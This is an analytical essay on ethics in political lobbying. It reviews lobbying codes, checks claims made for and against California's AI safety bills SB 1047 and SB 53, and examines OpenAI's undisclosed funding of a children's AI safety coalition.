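The most comprehensive text is the *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted a recommendation on lobbying in 2010 and revised it in May 2024. The revised text asks governments to publish who is lobbying, on whose behalf and for what, and to require disclosure of lobbyists' larger sources of funding. It covers influence through think tanks, grassroots movements, prominent personalities and targeted online advertising. The OECD also asks governments to ensure that companies' lobbying is consistent with their commitments on responsible conduct, and to protect people who scrutinize lobbying from intimidation and abusive lawsuits.

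These recommendations are for governments, and the document only "encourages" companies and nonprofits to follow them. The OECD reports that Austria, Chile, France, Ireland and the European Union have drawn on them for their own rules. But Anticor.world's *The OECD Issues an Overview of Anticorruption and Integrity Measures* reports that 17 of the 38 OECD members had lobbying laws, and only 11 had a code of conduct with penalties.

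American lobbyists have written codes for themselves. Miller (2006) included the code of the American League of Lobbyists, which he led, in *Lobbying Reform*, his testimony to a Senate committee. Under the code, lobbyists should be truthful with officials, correct significant factual errors promptly and treat adversaries with civility. They should also advance the client's interests "vigorously and diligently", which reflects the adversarial view. The code has an article on keeping client information confidential, but none that requires lobbyists to disclose who the client is, beyond a general duty to obey the law.

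Miller described the code as voluntary. He was testifying during the scandal over Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who had cheated his own clients, and he told the senators that Abramoff had never belonged to the league. He said this to defend the profession, but it also shows how easily a lobbyist can avoid a code that covers only members. The Ohio Lobbying Association's *Model Standards of Conduct* contain much of the league's wording and are no stricter, since lobbyists are only "strongly urged" to follow them.

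Public relations has a much stricter rule on hidden sponsors, but almost no enforcement. The code in the Public Relations Society of America's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* lists as misconduct both letter-writing campaigns for undisclosed clients and paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings. Members may not get around the code by handing questionable work to someone outside the society.

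PRSA's advisory *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2004) adds that assisting a group with an undisclosed sponsor or a misleading description of its goals is malpractice, even if it is lawful. Its invented examples, drawn from across politics, include a "Coalition for Better Food" that farm interests fund to weaken pollution rules and a "National Association for School Safety" that turns out to campaign for gun control. But PRSA no longer emphasizes enforcing its code. It can still expel members whom a court has convicted, or a government agency has sanctioned, for conduct that breaches the code. Running a legal front group would not meet that condition.

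Those codes cover the people a company hires, while Carnstone's *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020) is for the companies and civil society organizations that commission the lobbying. According to The Good Lobby's *Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024), Carnstone's framework grew out of civil society groups' effort to hold their corporate partners accountable during a dialogue. The terms of that dialogue are still confidential, even though the framework is meant to promote transparency.

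Carnstone, a consultancy, has a voluntary framework for lobbying with five principles: legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity. Carnstone judges lobbying by its process and holds companies and charities to the same standards, whatever their cause. Under the framework, an organization should be able to make a public-interest case for its positions, and it should publish the outcomes it seeks and most of the materials it gives officials. If its trade association lobbies against its stated views, it should try to change the association's position and eventually withdraw support. It should preferably avoid political donations, and it should not spend so much on lobbying that it crowds others out.

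Canada has gone further by giving its Commissioner of Lobbying power to investigate breaches of a lobbying code and report publicly to Parliament. The commissioner's *Lobbyists' Code of Conduct* (2023) requires lobbyists to identify their client and purpose and take reasonable steps not to mislead, including when they urge the public to contact officials. The code applies to nearly 7,000 registered lobbyists, according to the commissioner. An American version of the duty not to mislead would face the objections that defeated state laws against campaign lies.

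### "It is legal and everyone does it"

A campaigner accused of breaking one of these voluntary standards has an obvious defense, which runs as follows:

1. The conduct is legal.
2. Everyone else in the fight does it.
3. Conduct that is both legal and common is acceptable.
4. Therefore the conduct is acceptable.

Campaigners sometimes overstate how clearly the law permits their conduct. The Federal Election Commission cannot rule on a complaint when it lacks a quorum, so the absence of a penalty is then weak evidence that the conduct was legal. Legality can also depend on the place, since a lie to a legislator may be lawful in Washington and unlawful in Sacramento.

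Anyone who defends a tactic by saying that everyone else uses it needs evidence that the others do the same thing. The fact that all the leading AI developers lobby does not show that they all hide their funding. Even a universal practice may still be bad, as it would be if every runner in Heath's race took steroids.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which misunderstands why the law is so permissive. The courts that struck down bans on campaign lies preferred to let people answer the lies with rebuttal. Criticism of a dishonest campaign is part of that rebuttal, so the law's tolerance gives critics no reason to keep quiet. Ostas likewise concludes that honesty in lobbying has to depend on personal ethics and reputation, with the press and outside groups keeping watch.

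Philosophers of competition reject the premise on more general grounds. Wayne Norman, writing for the Kenan Institute for Ethics at Duke University, observes that rules and referees cannot catch everything. People admire a politician who refuses to exploit an opponent's private life, even if she loses the election as a result. Heath writes, in a passage from his book quoted in *Book Reviews*, that competitors should "respect the spirit of these rules" where the explicit rules fall short.

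A better defense of the third premise is that people disagree about ethics, a company needs to know in advance what it may do, and critics can easily invent strict standards that they apply only to their enemies. This complaint is fair, and it is a reason to prefer standards that the campaigner has accepted, or that follow from the purpose of public debate, over a critic's personal taste. But it does not make the law a complete guide to conduct, especially not for a campaigner that lobbied to keep the law weak.

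The remaining defense is that a campaign that shows restraint alone will lose to less scrupulous rivals. Suppose two rival campaigns each decide whether to name their funders. In this illustration, higher scores are better, and each cell gives Campaign A's score first.

| | Campaign B names its funders | Campaign B hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign A names its funders | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Campaign A hides them | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

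Campaign A scores one point more by hiding its funders, whatever campaign B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore hide their funders and score 1, although both would have scored 2 by being open. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Heath uses to explain why people litter in subway cars. The campaigner's fear of losing is therefore reasonable, because an honest campaign may lose as a result of its honesty.

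However, the table leaves out the voters. Hiding a funder helps a campaign mainly because some voters would discount the message if they knew who had paid for it. Disclosure may lose the campaign those votes, but it is hard to see why voters should be denied information they would have used just to spare the campaign that loss.

The fear of losing is a better excuse for competing harder than for cheating. A campaign may reasonably match its rival's spending and hire as many lobbyists, although Carnstone would object if the spending crowded others out. Lying because the other side lies is closer to cheating. The usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that binds both players, so a campaigner that says it cannot disclose alone should support a rule requiring everyone to disclose, unless it has a separate objection, such as the risk that donors will face harassment. The same reasoning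 applies to advocates of regulation who want to copy their opponents' tactics.

### The same advertisement under two names

Suppose a chatbot company opposes a bill in Congress that would require age checks. In a television advertisement, it correctly says that parents would have to upload an identity document before their teenagers could use a homework chatbot, and it asks viewers to call their senators. The advertisement runs under the company's name in one city and under the name of a group called Parents for Private Learning in another. The company's consultants set up that group last month, and it has no parents in it.

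The script is true in both cities. Viewers who see the company's name know that the sponsor may lose customers if the bill passes, and they can wonder what it has left out, perhaps a requirement that companies delete the documents within a day. Viewers who see the parents' name wrongly believe that a group of parents has studied the bill and opposes it.

The parents' version misleads viewers about who paid for it and about whether the group has any parents. Either problem can occur without the other. If small print names the company as the funder, viewers can find out who paid, but the group still has no parents. If the group is real, and its 5,000 members voted to oppose the bill before the company secretly gave them money, the opinion is genuine, but viewers cannot tell that a company with a stake in the bill paid to broadcast it. If that group disclosed the grant, neither problem would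 remain, and allies may fund each other openly.

One could object that a statement's truth doesn't depend on who makes it, and that naming the funder only encourages people to attack the messenger. Anonymous political writing also has a respectable history, and the Supreme Court has protected it. But readers of an unsigned leaflet know that they don't know who wrote it, and putting the parents' name on the message removes that reason for caution.

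The standards lead to different judgments of the two advertisements. Federal lobbying law leaves the cost of the airtime largely unreported in both cities. Only the version under the parents' name violates the public relations code. Both could be wrong under Heath's approach, because the company should not fight age checks for profit if they would correct a market failure.

### Five questions about a campaign

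Heath's rule against blocking corrective regulation is hard to use as a test of conduct, because it requires first deciding whether the bill is corrective. Carnstone's limit on disproportionate spending raises the deeper dispute over whether political spending is a form of speech. The other standards in these accounts and codes reduce to five questions that an outsider can ask about a campaign on either side.

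1. Is it true? The overall impression matters as well as each sentence, and the public relations code treats misleading omissions as a kind of lying. A forecast that a bill will destroy jobs cannot be true or false yet, so the test is whether the speaker has evidence for it. A speaker who discovers an error should correct it.

2. Who pays? The answer has to reach the original source of the money. The OECD warns that the name of a registered organization may not reveal its owner or who ultimately benefits from its lobbying. A funder can also appear in an official filing and still be invisible to the people watching the advertisement.

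3. Whose voice is it? The people whose names or faces a campaign uses should hold the view it attributes to them. Payment alone does not make an opinion false, but it does have to be disclosed.

4. Does it threaten anyone? Lobbying.ie's *Code of Conduct*, Ireland's official code, tells lobbyists not to put undue pressure on public officials, and the OECD's recommendation extends protection to critics. Promising to campaign against a senator over her voting record is ordinary politics. Threatening to expose her private life unless she changes her vote is not. Lawsuits are harder to classify, since a company may have a sound claim against a critic or may only want to make criticism expensive.

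5. Does it match what the speaker says elsewhere? The comparison should include private lobbying and the positions of any trade association the speaker funds. A company can change its mind, and if it explains the change openly there is nothing to criticize. If it praises regulation in public while its lobbyists work to kill the bill, it needs to show that its objection is to that particular bill.

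## False and misleading claims about bills

A campaigner can misdescribe a bill in several ways, some worse than others. Imagine a bill that requires a permit for any drone heavier than 25 kilograms. An opponent who has read it and tells hobbyists that they will need permits for toy drones is lying. If he tells them only that "drone owners could face $10,000 fines", he is telling the truth, but he misleads people whose drones are too light to need a permit. If he predicts that the bill will drive drone makers to Nevada, his claim is unsupported unless he has evidence. If the bill is unclear about whether the 25 kilograms include cargo, two careful readers could disagree about delivery drones without either deceiving anyone.

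A speaker lies only if they know the claim is false, which outsiders can rarely prove. Outsiders can more easily show that the claim was false and that the speaker could have checked it.

Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 made specific written claims about its text, so outsiders can check them. But legislators amended the bill eight times between March and early July 2024 and again in August, so a claim could be true of one version but not the next. The table compares the June 5 and July 3 versions of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the final bill as described in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Training "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

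| | June 5 | July 3 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | The same, plus any covered model that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Over $100 million in training costs, or over $10 million in fine-tuning costs |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
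| Penalty for a knowingly false certificate | Criminal (perjury) | Criminal (perjury) | Civil |
| Shutdown capability | Copies on computers that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controls | Covered models, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| When the state can sue | After any violation | After any violation | Once critical harm has occurred or is imminent |

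### Prison for developers

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, circulated a letter against California's AI safety bill, and roughly 140 AI startups also signed the letter. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

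The June 5 text required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. A developer could also claim an exemption for a model it judged safe, again under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a good-faith error about the exemption still counted as complying if it promptly reported the error and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

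Y Combinator's jail claim was false. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called it "categorically false" because perjury requires an intentional lie. Brookings agrees that a California court can convict someone of perjury only if they knew the statement was untrue.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the best reply in its August letter to Wiener. The firm conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause, which are very uncertain. It argued that a prosecutor might charge them for leaving out an unlikely disaster (a16z, 2024). This is a reasonable argument that the certificate would frighten executives, but it doesn't make Y Combinator's claim true, because an officer who never thought of a misuse cannot have lied about it.

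Opponents also had a sound objection to the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to judge a model before training it, even though they could not test it until it was trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

Some opponents described the penalty accurately. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, warned of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities", which was still alarming but much closer to the bill's text.

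A related claim overstated how certain developers had to be that their models were safe. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece published by Andreessen Horowitz on June 19, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, said developers would have to "prove that their models can’t possibly be used" for the harms listed in the bill. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators had added that definition on June 5, in the same round of amendments as the $100 million threshold. Midha discussed the threshold in his piece, so he knew about at least some of those amendments. This is the clearest sign in the campaign that a speaker should have known a claim was wrong, though he may have read only a summary.

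Midha's critics weren't perfectly accurate either. In *Lies and deception*, an article on the firm's campaign, Lovely wrote that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. But before June 5, the bill required developers claiming the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which sounds closer to what Midha described.

### Burdens on startups

Midha predicted that as computing became cheaper, the bill's threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt small developers. He said the $100 million condition had the same flaw, but that condition would exclude more models as prices fell. If computing became cheap enough, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. The Assembly committee noticed this and said legislators might eventually have to update the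 figure.

The $100 million clause counted only computing power, at average cloud prices, but Midha also called it an open question whether salaries and data were included. Andreessen Horowitz later asserted that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some had raised more than that from investors. That is a poor measure of the computing cost of one model, because the money funds the whole company.

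The firm's position on fine-tuning was better supported. Wiener had written that the bill covered "only models that cost over $100 million to train", although he mentioned fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter. By July the bill also covered some fine-tuned models, with no minimum cost for the fine-tuning. The difference probably mattered little in practice. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which most small companies can't afford. The final bill added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

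Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill placed its duties on "developers", whom it defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Brookings says the firm misconstrued this definition. The firm also warned that at least three existing models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. That threshold did not apply to GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because their makers had not built them by fine-tuning a covered model.

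Startups might still have suffered indirectly, because a court could have ordered a developer to shut down a model, and businesses that had built products on it would have lost access. Andreessen Horowitz also made this argument, which was fair.

### The shutdown requirement and open-source models

Developers of open-source models let anyone download and modify them, and cannot switch off other people's copies. Y Combinator said the shutdown and safety-testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Midha said the bill's legal risks would leave American open-source research "completely crushed".

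Calling the requirement in the June 5 text a ban was an exaggeration, because the text did not require developers to shut down copies on other people's laptops. It also exempted models that people obtained under a standard license without separate negotiation, which is how open-source licenses usually work. The Chamber of Commerce found this exemption hard to interpret, with some justification.

The committee then tried to simplify the clause but made it less clear. The new text defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the second phrase suggests that developers had no duty to shut down copies they did not control, but the first phrase contains no such limit. Wiener wrote that the amendment made the exclusion of open-source models "crystal clear", while Andreessen Horowitz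 replied that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. Brookings considers the text ambiguous, and this was an honest disagreement. The final bill added "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase.

Those words did not remove every risk for open-source developers. According to Brookings, people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly showed a lack of reasonable care. An opponent could have accurately said that the bill might discourage open releases of the most dangerous models.

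### Companies leaving California

Y Combinator's letter claimed that non-Californian companies would be "free from this burden as written", and that this would give developers a strong incentive to move. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

Neither statement matches the bill's text. Its definition of a developer neither exempted companies based outside California nor mentioned doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state law applies only within the state unless it specifies otherwise, so a developer could avoid the bill's requirements by moving out of California. Wiener compared the bill to California's data privacy law, which expressly covers companies that do business in the state. The same wording would have made his bill clearer.

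OpenAI (2024) predicted in its letter opposing SB 1047 that the bill would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". In support, it quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who had written only of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California.

As further evidence, Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of regulation there, and that Tesla and other firms had moved their headquarters out of California. The first example supports Lofgren's worry about withheld models. The second suggests that companies sometimes leave California, but not that safety testing would make them leave. Wiener was overconfident in the other direction when he responded to earlier warnings of an exodus by writing that "it never works out that way".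 Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can test either prediction.

The same firm's campaign website claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. This too was a forecast, and it depended on how much a safety plan would slow the few companies that had to write one.

### Supporters' claims

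Wiener's rebuttal also contained a false claim. To reassure startups about liability, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill at the time allowed the attorney general to seek a financial penalty for any violation. It required harm or imminent danger only for some stronger remedies, such as deleting a model. An August amendment that Anthropic had requested made his description roughly accurate. Nothing shows that he misled anyone on purpose, but he wrote the bill and was better placed than his opponents to describe it correctly.

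He also called the bill "light touch", as did *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on its passage. There are good reasons for the label, since developers did not need a license and could design most of their own safety plans. But the July text also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual outside audits from 2028. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power for the model, and later ones up to 30%. "Light touch" is an opinion, but it would mislead anyone who had not heard about the audits and penalties.

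Wiener told OpenAI that the bill asked large labs to do "what they’ve already committed to doing", as quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The labs had promised the White House that they would test their models, but they had not agreed to pay fines if they didn't.

The bill was more cautious about catastrophe than its publicity. Its findings state that future AI "may also have the potential" to create threats such as new weapons. The Assembly committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The press release on the bill's passage said the bill would protect society from AI-enabled weapons and "automated crime", but its opening did not indicate how likely these were. Midha dismissed the concerns as "entirely non-existent", which was a more confident forecast than the one in the press release.

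### Polls that describe a different bill

The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll in August 2024 that found 46% of likely voters against the bill. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024), a forum post, reproduces part of the question, which stated that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The question misrepresented the bill, because only developers that had spent enormous sums on computing power could face fines that large. Wiener made the same complaint to The American Prospect, where a Democratic strategist also called the question "really badly biased".

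The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a pollster that favors regulation, asked a fairer question that July. Its question summarized the arguments on both sides, including the warning that the bill would drive companies out of California and hit small developers hardest (AIPI, 2024). In the poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% said they would vote for it. Both figures are genuine, and AIPI led its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, with the more flattering one.

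After critics attacked its earlier surveys, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters still favored the bill. This is the most credible of the results because someone with the opposite bias had approved the wording, but it measures how voters reacted to a short description they had just heard.

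Advocates continue to frame polls in their own favor. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulating technology companies, polled Representative Jay Obernolte's California district. Its release, *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), said that most voters opposed his efforts to "weaken" protection against catastrophic risks. Voters could easily oppose weaker protection and still prefer one federal standard.

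### OpenAI's letter on SB 53

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Without naming the bill, he asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already made such an agreement and had announced that it would sign a parallel framework.

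Lehane's claim that the European code creates requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California" is defensible. The federal route was much weaker. By his own account, OpenAI's agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, covered evaluations of capabilities related to national security. SB 53 mainly concerned publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Under the proposal, a developer could have satisfied California by agreeing to tests that involved none of these things. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds calls the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the easiest rules.

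The letter also urged the state to spare startups, but SB 53's main duties applied to large developers. Lehane warned of a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports that the companies feared a modest reporting law would lead to heavier ones. That could happen, but CEQA is a poor comparison for SB 53 itself, because CEQA requires officials to review projects before approving them, whereas SB 53 did not make developers seek approval for a model.

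Lehane also wrote that "OpenAI is a non-profit". A nonprofit controlled the organization, but a for-profit company with outside investors sold ChatGPT. A reader who didn't know this might think the request came from a charity rather than a company.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later wrote that the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI #15* and calls this absurd. OpenAI's letter on SB 53 never used the word "oppose", whereas its letter on SB 1047 had it in the heading. Kwon's denial is therefore literally defensible, but it leaves out that the proposal would have excused OpenAI from the bill's requirements.

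### A thousand state bills

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. An OpenAI (2025) post about Lehane's letter warned of a patchwork made from "some subset of the 1,000" bills in state legislatures that year. Lawfare published a similar argument for preemption, which referred to 1,000 "AI-related bills" and noted that many would impose new obligations. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) was less careful, saying that the failed federal moratorium would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills".

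A bill can be related to AI without regulating it. Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposes preemption, cites Dean Ball's estimate that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. Ball had by then worked on technology policy for the Trump administration, so he had no obvious motive to understate the number. The Institute for Family Studies counted 276 enacted state bills connected with AI, but these included budgets that funded AI research. In an analysis published by Poynter (2025), the fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that most enacted laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as in health care, government and elections.

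Goodwin's version is false. OpenAI's is technically true because of the words "some subset", but readers will probably remember the figure of a thousand. An honest version of the argument would still be somewhat persuasive, since a few dozen conflicting laws could be expensive to comply with.

### What happened to the false claims

The Constitution protects most political falsehoods, so critics had to rely on other remedies. Voluntary correction achieved very little. Andreessen Horowitz answered Wiener's July letter in detail, but defended its statements about criminal liability and added new errors about fine-tuning.

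The legislature's own analysis did more to correct false claims. On June 18 the Assembly committee set out "to set the record straight" and explained the thresholds and the shutdown rule in plain language. It also amended the bill in response to the opponents' sound objections. But the committee was not neutral, since it also called the requirements "not onerous" and its amendment caused the confusion over shutdowns. The analysis did not stop the exaggerations either, as Midha's piece appeared the next day.

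Legislators also responded to some false claims by changing the clauses in question, replacing perjury with civil liability and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings thinks misrepresentation probably contributed to the second change, which it expects would have made safety work less rigorous. If so, opponents won a concession partly by attacking a requirement that the bill did not contain. There were also honest objections to the original wording, so nobody can say how much the false ones contributed.

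Press scrutiny was accurate but often late or ignored. The American Prospect challenged the Chamber's poll the month it came out. Brookings published its claim-by-claim check on September 27, two days before the veto. PolitiFact's breakdown of state AI laws appeared in June 2025, but Goodwin and OpenAI still used the figure of 1,000 in July and August. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by size and cost, a reason that did not rely on the claims about prison or an open-source ban. The false claims may have contributed to the pressure on him, but his explanation is not evidence that he believed them.

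The risk to their reputation is supposed to deter people from misleading officials they expect to deal with again. There is little sign that it did so in the campaign over SB 1047. A year later, Andreessen Horowitz was a leading funder of the industry's largest super PAC network, which gave politicians a new reason to stay on good terms with the firm.

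## Hidden funders, front groups and shell vendors

Anyone who doubts a claim about a bill can check it against the text, but finding out who is behind the claim is harder because the text doesn't show it.

An audience may not know who funded a campaign, who directs the group running it, or who did the paid work. For example, a hypothetical Harbor Families Alliance campaigns against fishing quotas. A cannery funds it, and the cannery's lawyers decide what it says. An advertising agency makes its commercials, some of which praise a congressman who is also the agency's client.

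Voters mostly need to know about the cannery's money, since a company that would lose income under quotas has a reason to leave things out. The lawyers' role matters more to a church or parents' group that the alliance invites to join. Many honest coalitions take corporate money, but a new member needs to know whether it will have a say or is only lending its name. Few voters would recognize the agency, but a reporter might, and could ask whether it passed on the congressman's campaign plans, because doing so could make the commercials an illegal contribution.

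### Whether a funder's name changes minds

Most experiments on whether a funder's name puts people off use attacks on candidates, not advertisements about bills. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an outside group's attack on a candidate and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those who received the information viewed the candidate more favorably than those who did not, which suggests that they discounted the attack. The effect depended on how the researchers presented the information.

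In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack ad from an unknown group worked better than one from a rival candidate, and that disclosing the group's donors removed the advantage. Groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones. Viewers weighing the donors' motives would probably have trusted small donors more, so perhaps they were reacting to the reminder that somebody had paid for the ad.

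Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) is closer to the AI dispute because it concerns legislation. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance measures, and Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. This was a survey, so the people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways. But when several measures all promise reform, the sponsor's name is probably the most useful fact a person can learn quickly.

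### The rival measures on children and chatbots

Californians nearly faced a similar choice on AI in 2026. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about media and technology, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other tech interests had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure so that voters could pass what Newsom had vetoed, and OpenAI proposed a competing one.

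On January 9, 2026, they dropped both and announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text. The measure would require chatbot companies to work out which users were children, give parents controls, and guard against material promoting self-harm. Companies could not target advertising at children or design chatbots to make them emotionally dependent. Independent auditors would report risks to the state attorney general, who could seek penalties.

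James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said the deal would save voters from the confusion of competing measures. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described what his company gained, telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate".

Some critics objected to the measure itself. State Senator Steve Padilla did not want it in the state constitution, where legislators would find it hard to revise. In March a coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) said the protections were too narrow and the measure would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

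These critics knew to write to OpenAI because it had openly backed the measure. The company had also pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. OpenAI was much less open about the group that spent the money.

### What the coalition's emails left out

The San Francisco Standard investigated the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition that spring, and other outlets repeated its findings. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts. It appeared on the blog of a company that sells virtual private networks, which people use to get around age checks. The company therefore has its own reason to dislike the measure, and the blog's reporting deserves more trust than its commentary.

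Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition on January 8, the day before the joint announcement, and OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. In February the coalition emailed child safety groups to ask for their support. The emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March the coalition's public affairs firms had stopped promoting the ballot measure and were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". They had also dropped the small print naming OpenAI. When the coalition went public on March 17, neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

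The coalition listed fourteen member organizations at its launch. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third found out only when the Standard called. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had discovered the connection earlier and declined to join. Its director, Josh Golin, said he didn't want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children", Wilkins reported in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

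Common Sense Media had written the measure, so the line about it was true, though incomplete. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the coalition wasn't "outright lying" but that its emails were "pretty misleading". Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

The nonprofit leader's description is more exact, because these members were real organizations and presumably agreed with the principles they endorsed. But their names suggested to legislators and the public that independent child safety advocates had examined and approved the proposals. Some members did not know they had been recruited by a company the rules would cover, so they never had the chance to ask what the principles left out.

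The emails may also have falsely named the offices of some Assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to the coalition.

OpenAI and coalition members responded to the criticism by saying, "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the ..." according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. This response defends the policy but doesn't explain the emails. OpenAI could have argued that it had announced its support in January and that anyone who searched for the act's name would have found the announcement. That argument would be reasonable for the February emails, which promoted the act, but weak for the March emails, in which recipients were asked about general principles and had little reason to search.

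Zukas and Gizmodo both suggest another motive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also chairs World, a company that sells age verification and could gain customers from a law requiring it. This is a conflict of interest that the groups would have wanted to know about. But neither account shows that it influenced the measure, and OpenAI had a more obvious motive, which was to influence the rules for ChatGPT.

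### A filing that the recipients never saw

OpenAI's role was on the public record all along, and anyone who looked up the committee could have found it quickly. In a January filing signed by Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, the company listed the committee under a name beginning "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI" to comply with California's naming rule for ballot committees.

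But the child safety groups received only emails. To look up the sponsor in state filings, they would have had to know that the coalition was a registered political committee and suspect that it was hiding something. The filings are mainly useful to journalists and opponents, who go looking for them. They don't help an organization that has no reason to be suspicious and must decide within days whether to add its name to a list.

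The small print may have disappeared because the coalition switched from a ballot measure to policy principles. California's strictest disclaimer rules apply to advertisements about candidates and ballot measures, and a request to endorse principles is not clearly either. But recipients needed the sponsor's name more in March than in February, because a list of principles gives a reader less to examine than the text of a law.

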